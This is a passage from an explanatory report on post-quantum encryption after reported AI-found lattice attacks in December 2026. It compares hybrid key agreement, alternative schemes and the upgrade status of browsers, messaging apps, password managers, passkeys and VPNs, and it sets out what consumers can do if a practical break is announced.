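The X25519 half accounts for 64 of the 2,336 bytes, or less than 3%. Dropping it would save almost nothing.

| X25519 | ML-KEM-768 | Can an attacker read the traffic? | What could cause this |
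|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | No | No practical attack on either |
| Fails | Holds | No | A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm |
| Holds | Fails | No | An ordinary-computer attack on lattices, or an error in ML-KEM software |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm and a much better lattice attack |

Office networks can use hybrids too, though some are harder to upgrade than others. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that Cloudflare had automatically upgraded its appliance for company offices on 11 February, mostly by moving it from TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.3 with a hybrid. Cloudflare's version for IPsec, another protocol that links offices, was still in a closed test because it had to work with other manufacturers' equipment. Before signing a contract, the insurance company should therefore check that its existing devices can use the same hybrid.

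### Why X25519 would not stop this attack

The lattice result belongs in the last row of the table. Claude's algorithm runs only on a quantum computer. Any machine powerful enough to run it could also break X25519 because, as CIRG noted, breaking the older methods takes far fewer quantum resources.

For an attacker with such a machine, breaking X25519 would be a short preliminary step. Phones and servers use fresh keys for each connection, so the attacker would have to repeat that step for every recorded session, but this would add little to the computation needed for the lattice attack.

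An improved version of the attack would probably still leave X25519 as the weaker half against a quantum computer. To reverse that, someone would have to find a quantum attack on ML-KEM that requires less computation than Shor's algorithm does on elliptic curves, and the attacks currently known require far more.

This weakens one of Aaronson's early reasons for calm, that engineers mostly deploy lattice methods in hybrids. That is reassuring about many possible discoveries, but not about a quantum attack on lattices. O’Shei (2026), in *Theoretical lattice speedups show why agility matters*, went further and called a hybrid of old and new methods, with algorithms that engineers can swap, "the only sensible defense". Swapping algorithms could help against a better version of Claude's attack, but the older half of the hybrid could not.

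The documentation for one piece of hybrid software, docs.rs' *mlkem-tls 0.2.0*, is more precise. It promises that traffic stays unreadable to "a classical adversary that breaks ML-KEM", meaning an attacker with only ordinary computers, but makes no such promise about one who breaks ML-KEM with a quantum computer.

The older half of a hybrid gives no protection against quantum attacks, which cryptographers have also studied less than attacks by ordinary computers. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, contrasted decades of failed attempts to break lattices on ordinary computers with much less work on quantum ones. In April that year, Yilei Chen had claimed a quantum algorithm for lattice problems close to those in use, but experts found a fundamental error after ten days. Cloudflare took the episode as a reminder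 that "we have a lot of eggs in the lattices basket".

A larger version of ML-KEM, which CIRG recommended wherever an application can support it, is more relevant to this attack. ML-KEM-1024 has four blocks along each side of its table instead of three, and Claude's algorithm needs much more computation as that number grows. RFC 10024 includes a hybrid that combines ML-KEM-1024 with a larger elliptic curve and has the phone and server each send 1,665 bytes. This precaution adds little overhead, although a future improvement to the algorithm might reduce the benefit of extra blocks.

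### What the older half is good for

Cryptographers who recommend keeping the elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) half mostly worry about software bugs. In June, Daniel J. Bernstein argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that bugs in post-quantum (PQ) programs justify "a blanket rule of always upgrading from ECC to PQ+ECC". He noted that readers can easily find problems in ML-KEM and ML-DSA software, and even demonstrations that exploit some of them. Bernstein designed X25519 and has a personal stake in it, but his argument does not depend on his reputation. Slides from TROOPERS, a security conference, similarly state that the new programs have yet to stand the test of time and that "mistakes are fatal".

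Programmers can make such a mistake even when the mathematics is sound. A program might take slightly longer when part of the secret key has a certain value, so an attacker who times many responses could work out the key. In a hybrid, the attacker would have the ML-KEM secret but still need the one from X25519. But combining methods does not help against every bug. An error that lets the attacker read the server's memory could expose both secrets.

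A hybrid also protects against new mathematical attacks that run on ordinary computers. In a footnote, CIRG mentioned recent work of this kind, separate from Anthropic's, that attacks structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time. It builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems always take exponentially long to solve. CIRG still described the best known attacks on the standards as far beyond practical reach. If someone made the new attack practical before large quantum computers existed, X25519 would keep the bank's traffic secret.

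The undisclosed findings support hybrid encryption more strongly than the lattice result does. Anthropic and OpenAI said those findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so the ML-KEM half of a hybrid should remain secure whichever older methods turn out to be weak.

Several official bodies nonetheless do not require hybrids. Before the lattice result, the NSA had said it was confident in the new algorithms and would not require hybrids for security on classified and military networks, though it accepted hybrids where products needed them to work together. Britain's NCSC had described them as an interim step towards using post-quantum methods alone. NIST permits hybrids but does not require them. Germany's and France's security agencies, by contrast, have favoured them.

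The case against requiring hybrids is that they add code and that organisations will eventually have to remove the older half, which is a lot of work for an agency with thousands of systems. The lattice result hardly affects this dispute, because the older half would not stop Claude's attack. For the banking app, the argument that hybrids protect against software bugs seems stronger, since 64 extra bytes would guard against a bad bug in ML-KEM. Signatures are harder to judge. A browser would have to check two kinds of signature on each certificate, and an organisation can replace a weak signature method before anyone exploits it, with no recorded secrets left exposed.

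### Second post-quantum methods

To protect recorded traffic against a practical version of Claude's attack, a hybrid would need a second scheme that also resists quantum computers but does not rely on structured lattices. The CIRG panel encouraged hybrids of schemes with "different mathematical foundations", which could include two post-quantum methods as well as an old and a new one.

HQC, the backup NIST has picked, is based on error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from transmission. In code-based encryption, the sender damages the message on purpose, and only someone with the private key can efficiently repair it. HQC uses a repeating pattern to keep its keys small, a trade-off similar to that of structured lattices. But the underlying mathematical problem is different, and Anthropic's papers do not describe an attack on it.

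Classic McEliece, a code-based method with roots in the 1970s, has a longer record of surviving attacks. But its public keys are large, at more than 200 KB according to the privacy site stealthcloud. It would be impractical for a phone to send a new key each time it opened a banking app, though two offices that exchange keys once and keep them could use the method more easily.

Unstructured lattices looked stronger after Anthropic's work. The best-known encryption method based on them is FrodoKEM. Its middle version sends nearly 16,000 bytes in each direction, about fourteen times as much as ML-KEM-768. A device usually sends only about 14,000 bytes before waiting for confirmation that they arrived, so FrodoKEM would often add a delay as well as data. It also relies on lattices, so an attack that needed no special structure could affect both FrodoKEM and ML-KEM.

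| Method | Job | Mathematics | Approximate size in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | Structured lattices | 1,184 sent, 1,088 returned |
| HQC, middle version | Key agreement | Codes | 4,500 sent, 9,000 returned |
| FrodoKEM, middle version | Key agreement | Unstructured lattices | 15,600 sent, 15,800 returned |
| Classic McEliece | Key agreement | Codes | More than 200,000 sent, 100 to 200 returned |
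| ML-DSA-44 | Signatures | Structured lattices | 2,420 per signature, 1,312 per public key |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signatures | Signatures | Hashes | 7,856 per signature, 32 per public key |

If the bank combined X25519, ML-KEM-768 and HQC, the phone would send about 5,700 bytes and receive about 10,100. That is nearly seven times as much as with the present hybrid, but less than many web page images. The extra data would be reasonable for medical records that must stay private for decades. But none of the three hybrids in RFC 10024 includes a second post-quantum method, so ordinary browsers and servers would first need a new standard.

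NIST already has a signature standard that avoids lattices. SLH-DSA, published on the same day as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, relies only on hash functions. Cryptographers understand hash functions well, and hash-based signatures are about as old as RSA. But these signatures cannot replace ML-KEM, because they provide no way to agree on a key.

SLH-DSA signatures are also large and slow to create. With the smallest ones, the signatures and public keys in a typical web connection would take about 39,300 bytes, compared with about 14,700 for ML-DSA-44. Neither drawback matters much for a software update, because the maker signs it once and 8,000 extra bytes add little to a download of several gigabytes. SLH-DSA therefore makes more sense for updates than for websites.

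Engineers might prefer to wait for a smaller alternative, but some think there isn't time. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had drafted an article advising people to adopt post-quantum key agreement now and take longer to redesign protocols around bigger signatures. He abandoned that advice in *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines* because the work might have to finish by 2029 instead of 2035. He wrote this in April, before anyone outside Anthropic knew of the lattice result, but the deadline still limits how long organisations can look for alternatives.

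### What agility adds

Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, could help against an improved version of Claude's attack where X25519 could not. If researchers published a worrying improvement in 2029, the bank could add HQC to its server's list of supported algorithms, wait for phones to support it and then remove ML-KEM. Traffic sent after that would no longer depend on structured lattices.

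Traffic sent before 2029 would still depend on the algorithms being replaced. A hybrid protects recorded traffic as long as one of its two algorithms remains unbroken, whereas the ability to switch algorithms protects only traffic sent after the switch. An insurer sending medical files that must stay private for years may therefore want to add a second post-quantum method in advance. For card payments, the ability to switch later is probably enough.

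Agility also requires something to switch to, which is one reason CIRG wanted standards bodies to approve more public-key methods, even if they are less efficient. Cloudflare wrote in 2025 that no real alternative to lattices works everywhere. Even if a company designs its software perfectly, it can't switch if the only replacement is too large for its card readers.

Knodel wrote that cryptography is "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". That is true of TLS, but much less so of equipment with one algorithm fixed in a chip. O'Shei preferred agility to "premature standard-picking", but an organisation still has to choose what to run in the meantime.

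Keeping many algorithms available is also risky, because each one adds code that may contain bugs and may give an attacker a weaker method to exploit in a downgrade attack.

Companies that issue certificates face an early test of how quickly they can change keys. The network engineer Mattke (2026) wrote in *AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else* that Chrome will stop trusting issuers' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, about fourteen weeks after his article. Issuers that already have a suitable key in browsers can start signing with it. The others have to create one and get it accepted by then, and their customers may also need new certificates by that date.

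## Which phone and laptop protections were already upgraded

Software updates had already brought post-quantum encryption to several everyday programs. In a guide published on 30 November by the news site Implicator, Marcus Schuler wrote that browsers, Apple devices, Signal and iMessage already had a post-quantum layer, while WhatsApp, passkeys and the way password managers wrap keys were behind.

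Schuler's guide appeared hours before Anthropic's papers and two days before the US advisory, so it could not account for either. Ryan saw no sign that the new attacks weaken the upgraded programs on Schuler's list, even though those programs rely on structured lattices. The programs also combine lattice methods with the older ones, a hybrid design that Apple chose so that an update could not leave a device less secure than before.

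The advisory makes the programs that were behind on upgrades look somewhat worse. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the undisclosed findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so an app that uses those standards has a protection that WhatsApp lacks. Nobody has said publicly whether the findings affect WhatsApp. The advisory also gave consumers nothing new to do. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA addressed its notice to operators of national security systems, who already faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's rules.

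Schuler's sorting is therefore sound, although "Apple devices" is too broad a category and passkeys need to be judged differently from WhatsApp. The table adds Android, Windows and VPNs.

| Protection | Job | State in December 2026 | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Safari and most other browsers | Key agreement with websites | Upgraded, but works only if the website supports it | The user, by updating, and the website's owner |
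| iMessage | Key agreement between Apple devices | Upgraded since iOS 17.4 and macOS 14.4 | Nobody, on a device with those versions or later |
| Other connections on Apple devices | Key agreement with servers and between iPhone and Apple Watch | Upgraded since version 26 of Apple's systems | The user, by updating |
| Signal | Key agreement between phones | Upgraded, with fresh post-quantum keys during conversations | The user, by updating |
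| WhatsApp | Key agreement between phones | Upgrade under way | The vendor |
| RCS, the default messaging on Android | Key agreement between phones | Not upgraded | The vendors |
| Windows programs other than browsers | Mostly key agreement with servers | Varies by program | The vendor |
| Consumer VPNs | Key agreement with the VPN's server | Varies by provider | The vendor, then the user by updating |
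| Shared vaults in password managers | Wrapping keys | Behind, though products differ | The vendor |
| Passkeys | Signatures | Mostly older methods | Device makers and websites |
| Encrypted disks | Scrambling stored data with AES | Little affected | Nobody |

### Apple, Android and Windows

Apple added post-quantum encryption to iMessage in 2024. It extended the protection to ordinary web connections, and to the link between an iPhone and an Apple Watch, in version 26 of its iPhone, iPad, Mac, Watch and TV systems. On Macs, the same version upgraded SSH, a method for logging in to another computer remotely.

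An iPhone's protections depend on its iOS version. The iPhone XR, for example, can run iOS 18 but not iOS 26, so it has post-quantum iMessage but not post-quantum web browsing. Installing another browser will not usually help, because in most countries iPhone browsers have to use Apple's engine.

Apps also get the new encryption if they connect through Apple's standard networking functions, which turn it on by default. If the banking app in the café works that way, the bank's programmers may not have had to change the app. If they wrote their own networking code, they have to upgrade it themselves. In both cases, the bank's server must also support the new encryption.

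Apple has also published the source code of its encryption library, including its versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as 9to5Mac reported. Outsiders can now check the code for the programming mistakes that cryptographers worry about in new software, though some may still be undiscovered.

Chrome on Android updates through the app store, separately from the operating system, so a phone whose manufacturer has stopped issuing system updates can often still get a current browser. The phone's default messaging is in a worse position, as the section on WhatsApp and RCS explains.

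Chrome on Windows also has its own encryption code, so it does not have to wait for Microsoft. Other Windows programs often use the system's built-in encryption. *Passkeys gain momentum*, a 2025 issue of Feisty Duck's encryption newsletter, noted that Microsoft had added post-quantum algorithms to its early-adopter channel. This let programmers test the algorithms but did not upgrade people's email programs, because each program also has to use the new algorithms and find a server that accepts them.

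### Why a messaging app needs fresh keys

Each visit to the bank's website lasts a few minutes and starts with a new key agreement. A conversation in a messaging app can last for years after one initial key agreement, so the app needs a way to limit the damage if somebody steals a key.

Signal does this partly by changing the key for every message. It puts the current key through a one-way function to get the next one and deletes the old one. A thief who copies the current keys can't use them to recover earlier messages, a property called forward secrecy, but he can run the same function to get later keys.

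As two people reply to each other, their phones generate new shared secrets and mix them into the encryption keys. A thief who has stolen earlier keys does not know the new secrets, so he soon can no longer read new messages. Cryptographers call this post-compromise security, and they call the mechanism a ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

Signal first added post-quantum protection only to the start of a conversation. The secrets that the phones agreed on later still came from elliptic curves alone. Suppose spyware copies a journalist's Signal keys in March and she removes it in April. An eavesdropper with an ordinary computer could not read the messages she sends in May. But an eavesdropper who recorded her messages and later got a quantum computer could solve each elliptic-curve exchange, combine the results with the stolen keys, and read her messages from March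 onward.

If nobody steals a user's keys, the post-quantum secret set at the start of a conversation protects all of it. Fresh post-quantum keys therefore matter most to people whose phones are likely to be hacked, and are a precaution for everyone else.

Connell and Schmidt announced Signal's Sparse Post Quantum Ratchet in October 2025 in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets*. It runs beside the old ratchet. For each message, the app mixes a key from each ratchet into a third key, which encrypts the message. According to the account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Signal’s Post-Quantum Cryptographic Implementation*, the mixed key keeps all the security of the old ratchet and adds protection against quantum computers.

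Signal can attach an elliptic-curve value to even a very short message without users noticing, but an ML-KEM-768 public key is 37 times as large. Signal therefore splits the post-quantum key material across several messages, so the phones agree on new post-quantum secrets less often than on new elliptic-curve ones. A thief might keep his access a little longer before a new post-quantum secret locks him out.

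Since its first release, Apple's post-quantum upgrade to iMessage has added post-quantum keys both when a conversation starts and as it continues. Both people need recent software to be protected this way. An old iPad may weaken this protection even if its owner has a new iPhone, because iMessage encrypts a separate copy of each message for every device on the account.

### WhatsApp and RCS

WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the phones in the conversation hold the keys. Neither the owner of the café's wifi nor Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can read them. In the first week of December, the messages still lacked post-quantum protection. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews and Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, asked Meta about this for their consumer guide. Meta confirmed by email that it was adding the protection, according to the guide's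 German translation, *Mögliche Verschlüsselungskrise* (2026).

In April, Meta (2026) had published a long account of its move to post-quantum cryptography. It reported that it had begun to deploy the protection "across significant portions" of its internal traffic. It thanked five WhatsApp engineers for their help but announced no launch for WhatsApp users.

This order looks odd beside Meta's own ranking of risks, which gives the highest priority to anything an attacker can record now and decrypt later, including any app that uses the older key agreement. Private messages fit that description at least as well as traffic between data centres. Some of the delay is probably because WhatsApp is harder to upgrade. Meta controls both ends of an internal connection, but WhatsApp has to work between billions of phones, many of them old, and a mistake could stop people from reading their messages.

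Meta also described five levels of readiness for each use of cryptography. At the lowest, a team does not know about the quantum threat. At the middle level, "PQ-Ready", it has built the protection but not turned it on, perhaps because of cost. Only "PQ-Enabled" means the protection is working for users. Meta did not say publicly which level WhatsApp had reached, so "under way" could mean anything from a design to a nearly finished release.

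WhatsApp at least has a tested model to follow, because it uses the Signal Protocol, the same family of methods that Connell and Schmidt were upgrading.

RCS, the successor to SMS text messages, is the default on Android, and iPhones use it for conversations with Android phones. Those cross-platform conversations gained end-to-end encryption only in May 2026 (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, EFF), and they had no post-quantum layer in December. An iPhone owner can therefore have post-quantum encryption with a sister who uses iMessage, ordinary end-to-end encryption with a brother on Android, and no end-to-end encryption with a cousin whose phone can receive only SMS.

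The EFF suggested people consider using only apps with confirmed post-quantum support until other apps add it. This is good advice for a journalist protecting a source or someone discussing a medical condition. It seems excessive for a family arranging dinner, and it could do harm if half the family ended up on SMS.

Backups may deserve more attention than any of these upgrades, because a post-quantum key doesn't protect a message that somebody can read in a backup without breaking any encryption. Feisty Duck's *Messaging encryption has come a long way but falls short* pointed out that Apple can read iPhone backups by default, including the iMessages in them. The owner can prevent this by turning on Advanced Data Protection, but Apple may still be able to read the conversation in the other person's backup. Google encrypts Android backups by default, and Signal keeps its messages out of iPhone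 backups.

### What wrapping a key means

A password manager stores passwords in a file called a vault, which it encrypts with AES under a long random key. To store that key safely, it encrypts the key with another key, a step engineers call wrapping.

For a vault with one owner, the password manager usually derives the wrapping key from the master password. The vault and its key are then both encrypted with ciphers like AES, which a quantum computer barely weakens. A short or reused master password is a much bigger risk.

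Sharing is where public-key cryptography comes in. Suppose a couple share a vault with their bank logins:

1. Each person's app creates a public key and a private key, and the company's server passes the public keys around.
2. The husband's app wraps the vault key with his wife's public key and uploads the result.
3. Her app downloads it, unwraps it with her private key and opens the vault.

The company never sees the vault key. But if that key is wrapped with RSA or an elliptic curve, anyone who copies both the wrapped key and the vault can store them until a quantum computer can recover the key. This "harvest now, decrypt later" attack works on files stored on a server as well as on intercepted traffic. In 2022, thieves copied encrypted customer vaults from the password manager LastPass.

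To fix this, the company has to give every user a new post-quantum key pair and wrap every shared vault key again. Because ML-KEM cannot wrap a chosen key directly, the app uses it to produce a fresh random secret, then uses that secret with AES to wrap the vault key. Customers would only have to install the new version.

Rewrapping does not protect a copy of the vault that a thief already has. Changing the passwords would make most of that copy useless, and many people will have changed theirs by the time a quantum computer exists. Passport scans and answers to security questions stay useful to a thief for longer. People who keep many of these in a shared vault have more reason to ask the company about its plans than people who keep only passwords in a private vault.

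### Why a passkey faces a different risk

A passkey replaces a password with a digital signature. When a customer sets one up with a bank, the phone creates a key pair for the bank's website, keeps the private key and sends the bank the public key. At each login, the bank sends a random number, the customer unlocks the phone with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the number. The bank then checks the signature.

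Most passkeys use elliptic-curve signatures, so Schuler was right to list them as behind. But an eavesdropper gains nothing by recording a login today, because the signature is valid only for the random number the bank sent for that login, and the bank will send a different one next time. To get into the account, an attacker would have to forge a new signature while the bank still accepts the old passkey.

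Meta makes the same distinction in its ranking. It puts older signatures in the middle category because an attack on them cannot begin until a quantum computer exists. Within that category, it treats keys built into hardware as the harder problem. A phone maker can add a new signature method in an update, but the owner of a USB security key with a fixed chip may have to buy a new key.

Nobody has said that the undisclosed findings affect passkeys, and going back to passwords would be a mistake in any case. A customer can type a password into a fake bank page, but the phone offers a passkey only to the website it was made for. Passwords are also more exposed to quantum attacks. If a connection uses only the older key agreement, an eavesdropper can record the login and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. This would reveal a password but not a passkey, because a passkey login doesn't send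 the secret key.

The larger size of post-quantum signatures matters less for passkeys than for website certificates. A login needs only one signature, which takes 3,309 bytes with ML-DSA-65, the middle version of ML-DSA. The main difficulty is that the website, the browser and the device holding the passkey must all support the same method. Apple has given developers tools for ML-DSA since version 26 of its operating systems, but these do not convert existing passkeys. Customers will probably have to create new ones, website by website.

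More than one billion WhatsApp accounts had a passkey by August, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp drops its six-digit PIN for a full alphanumeric password* (2026). A passkey helps keep strangers out of an account but doesn't change how WhatsApp encrypts messages, so those users still have to wait for Meta's encryption upgrade.

Phones often copy passkeys to their owner's other devices through the cloud. The private key is encrypted before it is sent, and if that encryption depends on an older public-key method, a thief could keep a copy to decrypt years later, as he could with a shared vault. The stolen passkey would be useful only if the website still accepted it then.

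### Encrypted disks

Laptop disk encryption doesn't require agreeing on a key with another computer, so there is no key exchange for Shor's algorithm to break. FileVault on the Mac and BitLocker on Windows encrypt the data with AES, and the computer unlocks the key with the owner's password or a chip inside the machine.

That leaves Grover's algorithm, the quantum shortcut for guessing keys. For a 128-bit AES key, it reduces about 2^128 guesses to roughly 2^64 steps. A quantum computer has to take those steps one after another, which would take about half a million years at a million steps a second. A million machines working together would be only a thousand times as fast and would still need about 500 years. Cloudflare considers the attack impractical for similar reasons and does not want organisations to spend time on longer AES keys while they still have RSA to replace.

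The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Tahoe extends quantum-secure encryption* (2025) also described FileVault's protection as robust, and added that doubling the keys from 256 to 512 bits would make stored data safer. Mac owners have no setting for this, and by Cloudflare's reasoning they do not need one.

Disk encryption protects the files on a laptop that is stolen while switched off. Once the owner has logged in, malware on the laptop can read the files as easily as the owner can, whichever encryption algorithm the disk uses.

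### VPNs

A consumer VPN encrypts everything between a device and the provider's server, which then passes the traffic on to the website. Apple added post-quantum encryption to the built-in VPN client in version 26 of its operating systems, and made it easier for other companies to add it to apps that use the same protocol, IKEv2. The post-quantum encryption works only if the VPN server also supports it.

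Apple's change does not upgrade the many VPN apps that use a different protocol, WireGuard. WireGuard's key agreement uses an elliptic curve, but it lets both ends mix in an additional secret. A provider can use ML-KEM to agree on that secret and get a hybrid without redesigning the protocol. ExpressVPN already offers post-quantum connections. Customers of other providers have to check for them in the app's settings or the company's documentation, because "military-grade encryption" usually refers to AES, not key agreement.

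A post-quantum VPN can partly protect a customer whose bank has not upgraded its encryption. Someone recording a café's wifi would capture only the traffic between the phone and the VPN server, which has post-quantum encryption. An eavesdropper could still record the session between that server and the bank, where only the bank's older encryption protects it.

### How to check a browser connection

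On a laptop, a customer can check the bank's website in about a minute. In Chrome:

1. Open the bank's page, then open the developer tools from the browser's menu.
2. Choose the security panel and reload the page.
3. Find the description of the connection. It should name TLS 1.3, then a key-agreement method, then a cipher such as AES_128_GCM.

If the key exchange method is X25519MLKEM768, the connection uses the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, while X25519 or P-256 alone gives only the older protection. Firefox shows the same information in the developer tools' network panel, under the security tab for the page's own entry. The hybrid's key exchange group has "mlkem" in its name.

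The panel shows the key agreement for one connection. A bank's page may also load pictures, scripts or a chat window from other companies' servers, and each of those connections has its own key agreement. On an office laptop, the panel may show the connection to the employer's security filter, which opens a second connection to the bank.

Phones do not show these details as readily. Cloudflare runs a test page that tells visitors whether their browser used post-quantum key agreement to connect. A pass means the browser supports it, but a bank's server may not.

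An upgraded browser can use the hybrid only with websites that also support it. Apple's *Prepare your network for quantum-secure encryption in TLS* explains that Apple devices offer the hybrid automatically and fall back to an older method if the server does not recognise it. This keeps old websites working, but users see the same padlock and get no warning. Updating the browser again will not help. A customer whose bank has not upgraded can ask it to do so or avoid sending it anything that must stay secret for decades.

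Even with X25519MLKEM768, the bank still proves its identity with an older certificate.

Apps are harder to check than websites because they have no such panel. The EFF therefore wanted large services, such as Microsoft and Slack, to publish the state of their encryption in transit. This would take the companies little effort and would especially help Windows users, who otherwise have to guess what each program does.

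### How other guides compare

Three days after Schuler, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) reached much the same conclusions in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, having seen both announcements. They distinguished the lattice result from the government's warning and told users to keep their software up to date. They placed more of the responsibility on companies, which have to supply the updates. Their attempt to work out which algorithms the undisclosed findings affect is less useful, because their advice to users does not depend on it.

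Scribner (2026) wrote *Here's how to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise* for Axios readers who wanted a to-do list. He told them to turn on automatic updates, two-factor authentication and passkeys that day, and reassured them that they didn't have to fix everything at once. He opened by claiming that AI is reaching the point where it can "crack the codes" protecting people's digital lives, but the experts Geller interviewed had been much more cautious.

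Most of Scribner's steps are worth taking because they protect against stolen passwords and ordinary hacking, but a reader would not learn from them whether WhatsApp or Signal has post-quantum encryption. He also recommended iCloud Backup without mentioning Advanced Data Protection, so an iPhone owner who followed his advice could give Apple a readable copy of messages that iMessage had encrypted with ML-KEM.

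Automatic updates are the part of his advice that delivers post-quantum encryption, but the menus he listed update only the operating system. Signal, WhatsApp and Chrome on Android update through the app store, which has a separate automatic update setting that also needs to be on. Someone who turns on only system updates could have an up-to-date operating system and still be waiting for WhatsApp's post-quantum version after Meta has released it.

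## What consumers were told to do first if a practical break came

By 6 December 2026, nobody had announced a practical break of the encryption or signatures that ordinary phones, laptops and websites use. Anthropic and OpenAI had said that the undisclosed findings were no immediate threat to the public, as Johnson reported. Schuler's guide for Implicator nevertheless included steps for the day when somebody does announce one, in this order:

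1. Confirm the alert through a channel you already trust.
2. Install updates.
3. Change the secrets that crossed the broken channel, and the password of any account that reused them.

A household that did these things in reverse could end up worse off than one that did nothing.

### Confirming the alert

In *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare’s Warning Over AI Encryption*, Skinner (2026) quoted Ali Dehghantanha, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Guelph, who expected scammers to exploit the December warnings by robbing people with false alerts. He predicted calls and texts that would announce an "urgent security upgrade" or ask people to move their retirement savings "somewhere safe". He said that no legitimate bank or brokerage would ask for that, and that anyone who gets such a call should hang up and ring the number on the back of their card.

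That number is a good check because the customer had it before the alert arrived. The sender chooses where any number or link in the message leads, and a scammer who can write a convincing warning can also fake a bank's website.

Confirming a real alert may be slow. NIST posted its statement at 5.33 p.m. Washington time on 3 December, but Soghoian pointed out that neither its home page nor its news pages linked to it, so anyone checking a rumour there would have found nothing. Chenkai Weng, who works on applied cryptography at Arizona State University, told Skinner that even cryptographers did not know which methods might be weak. Knodel argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, so official silence on the day of a rumour is weak evidence either way.

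Consumers can usually install updates without first confirming that an alert is true, because an update from the phone's own settings does no harm if the alert is false. Confirmation matters most before they do something they would not otherwise do, such as installing a program from a link, reading out a code or moving money.

### Updating before changing passwords

In *Don't Panic!*, the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz (2026) used a bank password to explain what a recording could expose. An eavesdropper who has recorded an encrypted banking session could in principle try every possible key until readable text comes out. With a 128-bit key and one attempt a second, this could take about 10^31 years. If key agreement is broken, however, the attacker can read the password without guessing the key.

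A customer should normally wait to change her bank password until the browser's security panel shows that the bank's website has switched to the hybrid. If she changes it on Tuesday, the day of the alert, and the bank doesn't repair its servers until Thursday, anyone who recorded Tuesday's session can read the new password as easily as the old one. She would also think she had dealt with the problem.

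Waiting is also risky, because a thief may already have the old password. A consumer who sees a payment she doesn't recognize should phone the bank and ask it to block the account.

Two-factor authentication gives a consumer more time to change her password, since any login code in an old recording of her traffic has expired. But when someone sets up an authenticator app, the website usually displays a QR code containing the secret the app uses to calculate every later code. If that page was sent over a connection whose encryption has been broken, she has to replace the secret as well as the password.

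Schuler's list of things to change is sensibly short, since most people could change ten passwords in an evening but would probably give up long before two hundred. Email is a good place to start, because whoever controls the mailbox can reset many other passwords. Accounts that share a password come next, because thieves try stolen passwords on other websites. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy recommended unique passwords and two-factor authentication so that users stay safe elsewhere if one website becomes less secure.

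Lefkowitz told ordinary users that they did not need to do anything now, but might have to update something quickly within the next year, perhaps in as little as 100 days. He expected that they would be told to install a browser or operating-system version that had been out for a week or two, so people with automatic updates would already have it. Lefkowitz has worked on and off in information security but said he was not qualified to judge the cryptographic findings, so his 100-day figure is better treated as a reason to prepare than as a forecast.

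### Official advice to the public

Government bodies mostly addressed organisations. NIST called on organisations to upgrade faster, and on itself and other cryptographers to re-examine earlier projections. CISA had signed the joint statement of 2 December, which made "industry and the government" responsible for upgrading, as quoted by ABC News. In Britain, the NCSC told organisations in a news release to take urgent action.

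Martin reported that its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic. Whitehouse also said that people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates "will automatically get the uplift".

Whitehouse and Schuler agree about updates. Whitehouse had less reason to discuss replacing passwords, because he was describing a gradual upgrade with no known attack on the public. In an emergency, his advice would protect future connections but not those someone had already recorded.

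The NCSC also has pages for individuals on hacked accounts and suspicious messages, and a guide to spotting scammers who claim to be from the NCSC. That guide would be useful during an emergency, because people are more likely to believe a fake alert that carries the agency's name.

### If key agreement failed

Suppose a couple log in to their bank with a password, have years of messages in a chat app and share a vault in a password manager. None of these three services has post-quantum protection yet. Researchers announce a practical attack on the older key agreement the services use, and an eavesdropper has already recorded the couple's traffic.

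| | What the attacker can read | What an update repairs | What the couple can change | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank login | The password, balances and statements in recorded sessions | Later sessions, once the bank's server also supports the new method | The password and any authenticator secret | The attacker's knowledge of their income and spending |
| Chat history | Recorded messages and photos | Later messages, once everyone in the chat has the update | Door codes, card numbers and passwords they sent | The loss of privacy |
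| Password manager | The shared vault, if the attacker has copied both the vault and its wrapped key | The protection of new vault keys | The passwords in the vault | The exposure of passport scans and private notes |

The attacker can read only what somebody recorded. Deleting a chat from the couple's phones does not erase a recording of it, and if nobody intercepted the chat, the copy on the phones is no easier to reach than before.

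A vault with one owner should stay closed, because its protection does not normally depend on public-key cryptography. For the shared vault, wrapping the same vault key again with ML-KEM would have been enough before the break, but it would not help if an attacker had already unwrapped that key, because he could use it to open later copies of the vault. The company has to create a new vault key and encrypt the vault again with it. The couple should replace the passwords inside only after that.

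The couple might also consider switching to a passkey, since a recorded login does not reveal its private key. However, a real attack on elliptic curves would probably break signatures as well as key agreement, because the older versions of both rely on the same kind of problem, and most passkeys would then be vulnerable too. On modern websites, a fast way to factor RSA numbers would mainly affect signatures, because TLS 1.3 does not use RSA for key agreement.

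### If signatures failed

If attackers can forge signatures but key agreement still holds, the couple's old traffic remains unreadable. But they are in danger when an attacker gets between them and a website, perhaps on the café's wifi, while their browser still accepts the broken signatures.

The attacker presents a forged certificate in the bank's name, and the browser displays the usual padlock. US government websites, including NIST's, carry a banner stating that a padlock means visitors have "safely connected to the .gov website". After a signature break, the padlock would no longer be reliable, so the couple could not be sure that an alert on NIST's website came from NIST. Calling the number on their bank card or checking radio or television news would be more reliable.

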